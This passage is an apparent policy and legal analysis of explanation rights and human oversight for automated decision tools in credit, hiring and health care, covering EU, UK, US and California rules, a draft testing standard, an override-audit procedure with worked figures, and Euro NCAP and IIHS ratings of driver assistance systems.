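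This is good advice for inspectors, but an applicant can't run cases through the bank's tool and has to work with what the bank sends her. Some stated reasons are also less acceptable than others, even though there is no one true reason. If the bank writes that she would have got the loan without the missed phone payment, anyone with access to the tool can check this by removing the entry and running the tool again, and may find that the statement is false.

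A rule can therefore require that every stated reason pass such a test, even though many different reasons would pass. The rule can limit the bank's choice among them by requiring it to fix the method and the reference group before it decides any cases. It can also require the bank to list first the inputs an applicant can check, such as entries in her credit file.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

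Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that nobody had authoritatively settled how much explanation the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered much of that question for Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

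A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, then asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

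According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see. A member state can't adopt a general rule that excludes such information from the right.

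The judgment mainly protects the decision subject's ability to contest the outcome. It also protects faithfulness, since a company that describes a procedure it did not apply has not complied. But an explanation of how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual, and the company may have more than 100 to choose from. An authority that reviews the material behind a trade secrecy claim should therefore ask how the company chose its explanation, as well as whether the explanation is true.

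The right covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A bank could come under this rule if its officers nearly always follow an agency's score, but might not if they often depart from it. Records of how often officers override the score would be useful evidence.

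Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person helps make. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, these must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

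This helps the decision subject contest the outcome. It only partly protects faithfulness, because the deployer has to describe what the system contributed but not necessarily how it arrived at its output. A bank could truthfully write that the officer gave great weight to a risk score of 22% without explaining how the system produced that score. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, wants guidelines that go further. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that deployers give explanations without waiting for a request, and that people who don't receive a proper one can file a formal complaint.

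It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it applies now. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in section 1, which was postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody has the right until December 2027. Banks would be wise to prepare their explanations before a court decides.

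### Specific reasons in US credit law

American credit law protects faithfulness most directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act against many lenders, publishes a sample form listing common reasons. In a circular, the CFPB (2023) asked whether lenders that use AI may tick reasons on this form that don't accurately describe why they refused credit.

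Lenders must give specific and accurate reasons, and can't use the checklist if it doesn't reflect the actual reason, according to the banking association ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023). American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* gives an example. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of how she spends money, it can't just cite her "purchasing history". It has to identify the behaviour that counted against her.

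The CFPB has since withdrawn some of its guidance. In May 2025 it revoked *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which covered lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify their reasons for refusing credit. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several withdrawn items on AI and credit refusals, and notes that the CFPB might reissue some of what it withdrew. Lenders must still state specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and its regulations. But they now have less official guidance on how specific they must be, and a lender that wants to be vague has more room to argue that its reasons are specific enough.

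A specific reason also helps the applicant contest the refusal, since she can dispute a particular entry more easily than a general judgement. The American rule is weak because it assumes that a lender can identify the actual reason. With a complex model, the lender can choose the method that generates the reason. Courts or regulators would have to require that a stated reason pass a test on the model itself.

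None of these rights does much for the officer overseeing the system. The applicant receives her explanation after the officer has decided. Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires interpretable outputs, comes closest to protecting the officer's ability to spot errors. But a provider could comply by giving officers explanations that they find clear but that lead them to accept more wrong outputs.

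### A draft standard

A technical standard under the AI Act could close this gap by testing explanations on outputs that the tester knows to be wrong. For the loan tool, it might read as follows:

An inspector selects past cases in which the tool's output was wrong and others in which it was right, and the provider supplies the tool's explanation for each. Loan officers judge these cases under normal working conditions, seeing at random the output alone, the output with its explanation, or the output with a scrambled explanation. With the real explanation, officers must accept at least 10 percentage points fewer wrong outputs than with the output alone, and the difference must be unlikely to be due to chance. Their acceptance of right outputs must not fall by more than 3 points. They must also accept fewer wrong outputs with the real explanation than with the scrambled one. The inspector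 then changes each factor that the explanation names and reruns the tool, and the output must move in the stated direction in at least 95% of cases. The inspector also changes factors that the explanation does not name, and publishes any that matter more. Finally, people from outside the bank read refusal letters for files in which the inspector has planted a false entry that changed the outcome. At least 80% of them must identify the entry and say what evidence would correct it.

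The figures are starting points that a regulator would adjust according to the harm a wrong decision can do. Rules 1 to 4 test whether the explanation helps the officer, rule 5 tests whether it is faithful, and rule 6 tests whether it helps the applicant.

The inspector selects the cases, because the bank or the provider might choose errors that are easy to spot. The inspector should use errors the tool actually made, if there are enough of them. Testers often invent wrong outputs, but then they also have to invent the explanations, which may be much more or less convincing than real ones.

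The scrambled version works like a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test, in which researchers shuffled the factors and their weights in an AI's explanations and showed the results to doctors in 10 cases without telling them about the change. If loan officers do equally well with real and scrambled explanations, they are probably reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The bank should run this test only on closed files, so that no applicant's loan depends on a scrambled explanation.

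The third rule requires the most testing. If officers accept 30% of wrong outputs without an explanation, the inspector needs about 290 judgements of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20%, and more if each officer judges several. Providers can rule out some unhelpful explanations before running this test. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for medical AI, recommends comparing the main factors behind a system's correct and incorrect predictions. If the tool cites the same factors with the same weights whether it is right or wrong, officers are unlikely to learn much from reading them.

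Few of the explanations in recent experiments would pass. Theta's explanations would fail the third rule, because people accepted more wrong answers with them than without. The markings on the X-rays would also fail, because the improvement with the biased model was small and could easily have been due to chance. Theta's links to sources would barely pass. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and people accepted more of the right answers.

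The bank should remove an explanation from the officer's screen if it fails the third or fourth rule, because it does nothing useful there and may do harm. The bank would still have to explain the refusal to the applicant, and the same text might help her if it passes the fifth and sixth rules. If the text fails the fifth rule, the bank shouldn't send it to anyone.

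## Making human oversight duties enforceable

A good explanation doesn't help a loan applicant if the loan officer accepts the tool's output without reading the explanation. Lawmakers usually respond by requiring a person to oversee the system. This duty is hard to enforce because an inspector has to show that the oversight at a particular bank or hospital doesn't work. She can't rely on the overseers to report the problem. All the clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan trial denied that the system had misled them.

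### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
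- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

An inspector can test the stop button by pressing it and can ask an overseer what a score of 22% means, but checking whether the overseer remains aware of a bias is much harder.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

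Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the deployer's other tasks include following the provider's instructions, checking that the input data suit the purpose, and suspending the system if it malfunctions or creates risks. The 2026 amendments delayed both articles until December 2027 at the earliest but left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

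### Providers have the duty, deployers control the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they expect it to be difficult to enforce. One difficulty is that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, because it follows EU product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and a badly designed screen can cause over-reliance. But so can tiredness, workload, poor training and weak accountability, which are mostly under the deployer's control.

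Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, so the training and support that Article 26(2) requires should address it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is reasonable, but courts have had no chance to confirm it because neither article applies yet.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must do more than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The poor record of warnings supports their argument. But a provider could also go too far, for example by adding a note of doubt to every output. Overseers would then reject more correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the decision subjects.

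Some providers may not know enough about their own products to help overseers. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a checklist for tools that rank job applicants using another company's language model. The provider of such a tool is legally responsible for the whole system, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Recruiters then have less information for overseeing the rankings.

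### Why a breach is hard to prove

Courts often have to establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. But a provider accused of neglecting overseers' awareness of automation bias could argue that it only had to enable that awareness, and that it is not responsible for whether overseers were in fact aware. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument, again because oversight must be effective. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

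However, a single decision will rarely show automation bias. In the earlier 200-case example, the person ended up wrong in 26 of the cases where the system erred, but would have got 12 of those wrong without advice. If a court examined one of these 26 mistakes, the chance that the advice had caused it would be 14 in 26, or 54%, which is barely more likely than not. The court could calculate this only because the person had first answered every case alone, which few people do at work.

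Researchers get around this problem with experiments, but re-enacting a workplace for one lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions in which people worked. These experts could read what the provider told overseers about automation bias and check the time stamps on the overseers' decisions for signs of inattention. The CJEU depends heavily on what the parties submit. In past cases with uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

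People may also disagree about the right outcome. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider sells a tool that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider's own fairness test requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the shortlist fails the test. A recruiter might still approve it.

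The recruiter may have deferred to the tool, or she may have looked at the candidates and found the selection fair. With so few candidates, the percentage is a weak guide, since inviting one more woman would have raised it from 75% to 100%. The provider's threshold also does not bind her. She has to follow EU non-discrimination law, and courts applying it have relied less on statistics than on context and their own intuition. The provider, the employer and a court could each judge the same shortlist differently. Unless they agree on what she should have done, nobody can show that the tool led her to a wrong decision.

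A larger sample would narrow the dispute. If the tool had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation of the difference, and the recruiter would need a good reason for approving the list. But a court would still have to decide whether her reason was good enough.

### Systems exempt from the duty

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) lets providers decide for themselves that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. They can do so if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. A pattern-detecting system qualifies only if it is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".

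A school might use software that compares a teacher's marks with her earlier ones and flags any that look too generous. If she relies too much on the flags, she will lower marks that were right. The provider can cite her review as grounds for exempting the software, but Article 14 then no longer requires anyone to protect that review from automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers who claim the exemption to check their safeguards against automation bias in their self-assessment.

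The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this gap. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a person to the process, and a system that scores or ranks cases does more than a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are always high-risk. If a provider splits a tool into parts that look harmless on their own, authorities should assess the parts together.

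The Commission also says that proper review must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the system's result, and the system should provide information about any discrepancy it flags. But providers still assess their own systems, and the Commission's description of proper review does not include a test of whether reviewers can tell a good flag from a bad one.

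### How far the standards have come

In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon, so they proposed a "state-of-research" clause for the harmonised standards instead. It would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on automation bias and other aspects of how people work with AI. Similar clauses are common in technology laws, where they let rules adapt as methods improve.

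This clause would make it hard for a provider to rely on a warning alone. It would give much less guidance on what to do instead, because the best remedy depends on the system and the people using it, so each side in a lawsuit could find an expert to support its position. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to give more weight to research from public or independent institutions, but independent researchers also disagree with each other.

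The European standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overload, and measures for deployers to carry out. The two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure.

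According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the vote after public comment is positive. They also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts. These changes could speed up the final stages, but they give unions and patient groups fewer chances to object to a weak test. Meanwhile, national authorities offer their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

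A standard could require a checklist, a test or both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has heard of automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. It costs little, but a deployer could tick every box even if its staff accept every error. In a test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while someone recorded whether they spotted wrong outputs and overrode them correctly. Testing requires specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

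Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. A deployer with tidy paperwork and inattentive staff would then avoid the test, so an inspector should also test some deployers at random. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could pass, because a deployer can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

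### When a decision counts as automated

Under data protection law, it also matters whether the loan officer made the decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's consent.

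The word "solely" gives deployers a reason to add the kind of nominal reviewer that Crootof and colleagues describe. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) named their paper *Humanwashing* after the practice of advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe, without showing what that person contributes. They warn that the people affected may lose the GDPR's protection and learn very little about how the organisation reached its decision.

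Under the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, a score that a lender relies on heavily can count as an automated decision even if the lender's staff have the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank may train its officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the score, but if the score determines the outcome in practice, the decision is still automated.

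The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation. The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use, since most are now lawful if the organisation tells the people affected about them and lets those people comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

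California has a more specific test, in regulations from its privacy agency that took effect in January 2026. Businesses must give notice and a chance to opt out if they use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. These rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use automated technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

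Suppose two loan officers can override a tool, but both accept every flag it raises. One only glances at the score, while the other first reads and considers each applicant's bank statements.

| Test | Officer who glances at the score | Officer who reads the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | Probably automated | Arguable, depending on how far the score settled the outcome |
| UK | Probably automated | Probably not automated |
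| California | Automated, because she ignored other relevant information | Not automated |

None of these tests measures whether the person improves the decisions. The officer who reads the file might miss every error the tool makes, and in California the applicant would still have no right under these rules to opt out. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding a person does not exempt those systems from the Act's other requirements.

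### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that a better definition of human involvement would not be enough. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and official guidance. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defined the term precisely.

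Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the scoring tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

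Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score that cannot change any sentence is useless, and if it can change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

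Oversight policies can also shift blame to the person with the least control. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the technology blamed its operators. The operators were in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". They took the blame, which protected the technology and the people who chose it.

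Green would require a government agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, as the first of two stages. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that decision.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
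| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must also show that this improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the main problems, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the tool, and then monitoring once it is in use.

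In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the tool without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them.

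Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. He acknowledges that the Allegheny screeners overrode many of the tool's errors, and the sports specialists in the knee-scan trial did better with the system than they or the system did alone. But his remedy does not depend on that claim, because an agency has all the more reason to test oversight first if it works in some places and fails in others.

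Making human decisions the default has a more serious problem. If unaided officials are less accurate than they would be with the tool, people will suffer from worse decisions while the agency prepares its report and waits for approval. Green replies that agencies have other ways to improve their decisions, which is true but may not help people whose cases come up in the meantime. The written justification should therefore also report how often the existing process goes wrong.

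Public review can also give a bad tool the same false legitimacy that Green sees in human oversight. A council might approve a risk score after a hearing that few people attended, and the agency could later say the public had agreed to it. Public review does not fit private deployers well, since a bank has no council to approve its software. A regulator could review the bank's test results instead, though this would be less democratic.

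Green also argues that effective oversight can do harm by making an unjust tool harder to oppose. An accurate mass surveillance system would be an example. Testing overseers cannot resolve this objection, so legislators have to decide separately whether to allow such a tool, and should do so before anyone spends money on making its oversight work.

### An audit procedure

For tools that the law permits, an inspector can require the deployer to show how its staff perform across many cases, so that she doesn't have to prove what an overseer was thinking. The audit starts before the tool goes into use, when the deployer tests its staff on closed files with planted errors and reports the results. The deployer should repeat the test after a major update to the tool, a large change in staff or a sharp rise in workload.

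The test should use errors that nobody would dispute, such as a qualification the tool failed to read from a CV. In contested cases, such as the shortlist of three women and four men, the inspector can at least check whether the recruiter exercised judgement, by finding out whether she noticed the 75% figure and recorded a reason for approving the list.

Once the tool is in use, an inspector can use decision times to identify oversight that could not have worked. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours. She has at most 90 seconds per case. If reading a file takes four minutes, she can read no more than 112 of the 300. The inspector can then show, without psychological evidence, that most decisions were made without a full reading, and that the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

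When the workload is reasonable, decision times are harder to interpret, because a calibrated overseer will accept some outputs quickly. The inspector should therefore compare the time spent on high-confidence and low-confidence outputs. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each, she is probably not adjusting her checks to the risk. A long decision time is weak evidence of careful review, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

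Override logs should record the system's output, the overseer's decision and reason, and, where possible, which decision turned out to be right. The override rate alone can be misleading. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 50 wrong. If overseers override 40 decisions, ten of which were wrong, they correct ten errors but introduce 30 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 70.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
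|---|---|---|---|
| Output was right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Output was wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

An override rate of 4% can look like active oversight even when the overrides make decisions worse. Here, the overseers corrected ten errors and introduced 30, so the number of wrong decisions rose from 50 to 70. They had some ability to spot mistakes, since 40 random overrides would have caught only about two errors, but not enough to justify overriding so often.

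At another deployer with the same system, overseers might override only 12 outputs, 11 of them wrong. Their override rate would be 1.2%, and wrong decisions would fall from 50 to 40. An inspector who judged the two deployers by their override rates would favor the first, even though its overrides increased the number of wrong decisions.

This mistake can also appear in legal rules. Green describes guidance from European and British data protection authorities under which a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. To avoid that classification, a deployer could tell staff to override 4% of outputs. If staff picked those outputs at random, wrong decisions would rise from 50 to about 86.

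The total number of errors is a fair measure only if all errors are equally harmful. If the ten errors the overseers corrected would have left children in danger, and the 30 they introduced led only to unnecessary phone calls, the overrides may have been worthwhile. With these figures, the overrides do more good than harm if a corrected error would have been, on average, more than three times as harmful as an introduced one. The regulator should decide in advance how much more weight to give one kind of error than the other, because a deployer that has already seen its results can choose a ratio that makes them look acceptable.

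To find out which overrides were right, the inspector can ask independent reviewers to decide the cases again without seeing the system's or the overseer's answer. Reviewing all 40 overrides is enough to show whether they helped. Finding the errors that overseers missed takes more work. A random sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain about eight errors, suggesting around 38 in all 960, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 74.

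An inspector can measure how well staff catch errors more clearly by planting errors in the normal queue, because she knows where they are. If staff catch ten of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 10% and 34%. If the rule requires them to catch at least half, the deployer has clearly failed, and the inspector need not show that automation bias affected any particular decision. She should also check that staff still accept correct outputs.

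Comparing results across deployers helps regulators decide whom to sanction. If staff at many banks miss the same errors, the cause is probably the tool's design, and the provider should fix it. If one bank does much worse than others with the same tool, the inspector should look at its training and workload. Disciplining an individual officer makes sense only if she had enough time, information and authority, and her colleagues did the work properly under the same conditions. Otherwise she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

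The first sanction could be an order to correct the problem and repeat the test by a fixed date. If the deployer fails again, the regulator should suspend the deployer's use of the tool and require the deployer to offer a new review to people whose cases it may have decided wrongly. Fines would come next, and under the AI Act they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Articles 14 and 26, the same ceiling as for missing AI notices.

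Missing records should count as a failure in their own right, because otherwise the deployers with the weakest oversight would have the most to gain from keeping no logs. A deployer that finds a problem through its own tests and reports it should face a lighter sanction than one that waits for an inspector to find it. If both paid the same fine, deployers would have good reason to run as few tests as the law allows.

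## Rewarding systems that earn appropriate trust

Penalties can stop a bank from running oversight that plainly fails, but they give a provider little reason to exceed the minimum. Public ratings, certificates, exemptions from stricter rules, preference in public contracts and lighter liability could give providers that reason. Whoever grants such a reward must be able to tell a system that people rely on appropriately from one they merely like using.

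### Two tools that tie in a test

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that advise nurses whether a patient needs to see a doctor within the hour. Without a tool, nurses judge 70% of cases correctly, and their accuracy is the same on the cases a tool gets right as on the cases it gets wrong.

| Correct answers | Nurses alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | 70% | 85% | 82% |
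| When the advice is wrong | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Overall, if 90% of advice is right | 70% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Overall, if 80% of advice is right | 70% | 74% | 77.6% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. For tool A at 90%, the calculation is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 30 = 79.5. At that level the tools are practically tied, and A does better only when more than about 91% of its advice is right. At 80%, B leads by 3.6 percentage points. The nurses would do better without A if less than about 73% of its advice is right, whereas B remains useful down to about 45%.

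The hospital's managers would probably prefer A. On a yes/no question, a nurse has followed the tool if she is right after right advice or wrong after wrong advice. With 80% of advice right, nurses follow A in 82% of cases and B in about 74%. A's usage figures look better, and its users may well be more satisfied because they disagree with it less. Nurses make 36 fewer wrong decisions per thousand patients with B than with A, but nobody will notice this without a test.

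Economists would recognise the hospital's difficulty. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) compares using an algorithm to hiring a car mechanic. A customer who hires a mechanic because she lacks the time or skill to do the work also can't fully check it. Publishing the algorithm's code doesn't solve this, because even experts can't follow a sufficiently complex model. Dowding and Taylor conclude that trust should rest on institutions that help people evaluate systems and choose among them.

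The argument covers only harm to the user. The case for outside testing is stronger when the harm falls on a patient who had no say in the choice, because the hospital has less reason to look for the errors itself.

A rating should therefore report users' accuracy after correct advice and after wrong advice separately, alongside the accuracy of people working alone. A hospital could then work out the overall accuracy to expect with its own patients, for whom the tool may be right less often than in the provider's test. Tools are also easier to compare on accuracy after wrong advice. By the formula used earlier for planted errors, a tester needs about 42 wrong-advice judgements per tool to detect a difference between 30% and 60%, but about 2,400 correct-advice judgements per tool to detect one between 85% and 82%. Both numbers rise if each nurse judges many cases.

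A tool should not be rewarded for calibrated trust alone. If a tool is right half the time and every nurse ignores it, their trust is about right, but the tool is useless. A rating body could apply the standard suggested earlier for public decisions, which requires an overall gain and limits the loss when the advice is wrong. With a limit of 15 points, B would pass because its users lose 10 points, and A would fail because its users lose 40.

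### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

The most developed ratings of this kind are for driver assistance systems, which keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, but looking away becomes easier as the system drives better.

*Assisted Driving* (2026) is the current test protocol of Euro NCAP, an independent European organisation that rates new cars. Testers award up to 100 points for how well the car controls its speed and steering (vehicle assistance) and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver involved (driver engagement). The lower of the two becomes the car's score for "assistance competence". Testers then add up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers avoiding collisions, handling blocked sensors and stopping safely if the driver doesn't respond.

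| Grade | Points needed out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 160 |
| Good | 140 |
| Moderate | 120 |
| Entry | 100 |

Suppose a car scores 95 for assistance, 40 for engagement and 90 for backup. Its total is 40 + 90 = 130, which makes it Moderate. The manufacturer would gain nothing by improving the steering, but 30 more points for engagement would lift the car to Very Good. A car with perfect backup needs at least 60 points for engagement to get Very Good, the top grade, but only 40 to get Good. A car can therefore partly make up for failing to keep its driver attentive by protecting her in an emergency.

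The engagement score has four parts, worth 25 points each:

- what the name, advertising and handbook lead drivers to expect
- how clearly the car shows which functions are on
- whether the car notices that the driver is distracted, and what it does about it
- how the car responds when the driver steers

For the last part, testers steer as if to avoid a pothole. A car loses most of the points if this switches off its steering assistance, because a driver who has to restart the system after each correction may stop making corrections. For distraction, the car has to detect long looks away from the road, repeated short glances and phone use. A manufacturer can earn extra points by locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. But Euro NCAP caps the total, so a car can get full marks without this lock-out.

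In June 2025, under an earlier version of the protocol, Euro NCAP published grades for nine cars. According to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), four were Very Good, two Good and three Moderate. The Porsche Macan scored 85% for assistance competence and 92% for backup. The Tesla Model S scored 94% for backup but only 30% for competence. Its steering resisted the driver and then disengaged, and the system did not use the car's interior camera to monitor the driver. Euro NCAP concluded that the car failed to match its high level of assistance with similar driver engagement, "leading to possible overreliance".

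The Tesla shows both the strength and the weakness of the scoring. Its driving ability did not earn it a good grade, but its backup score still raised it to Moderate. The Volvo EX30 got the same grade with 62% for competence and 72% for backup, according to CarsGuide. A buyer who looked only at the grade would not know that the Tesla did far worse than the Volvo at keeping drivers engaged.

A more basic limitation is that these points are awarded for the car's features, not for how ordinary drivers behave in it. Manufacturers submit a file describing how their monitoring works, and the laboratory makes spot checks. The equivalent for the hospital's tools would be checking that the screen is sensibly designed without measuring whether nurses catch 30% or 60% of wrong advice. This compromise is understandable for cars, because testing drivers' responses to real failures on public roads would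 be dangerous. A hospital can plant errors in closed files, so a rating of its tools could also measure how often nurses catch them.

### The American safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, rates partial driving automation systems only on their safeguards against inattention and misuse, not on how well the car drives. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated none of 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

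IIHS engineers covered the monitoring camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel, and held a foam block the size of a phone. They expected the car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and to start slowing down within 35 seconds if the driver didn't respond. Lexus Teammate, the system rated acceptable, gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing down after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. But in each category, at least one system did well, so IIHS president David Harkey argued that the remedies already existed and that a software update might sometimes be enough.

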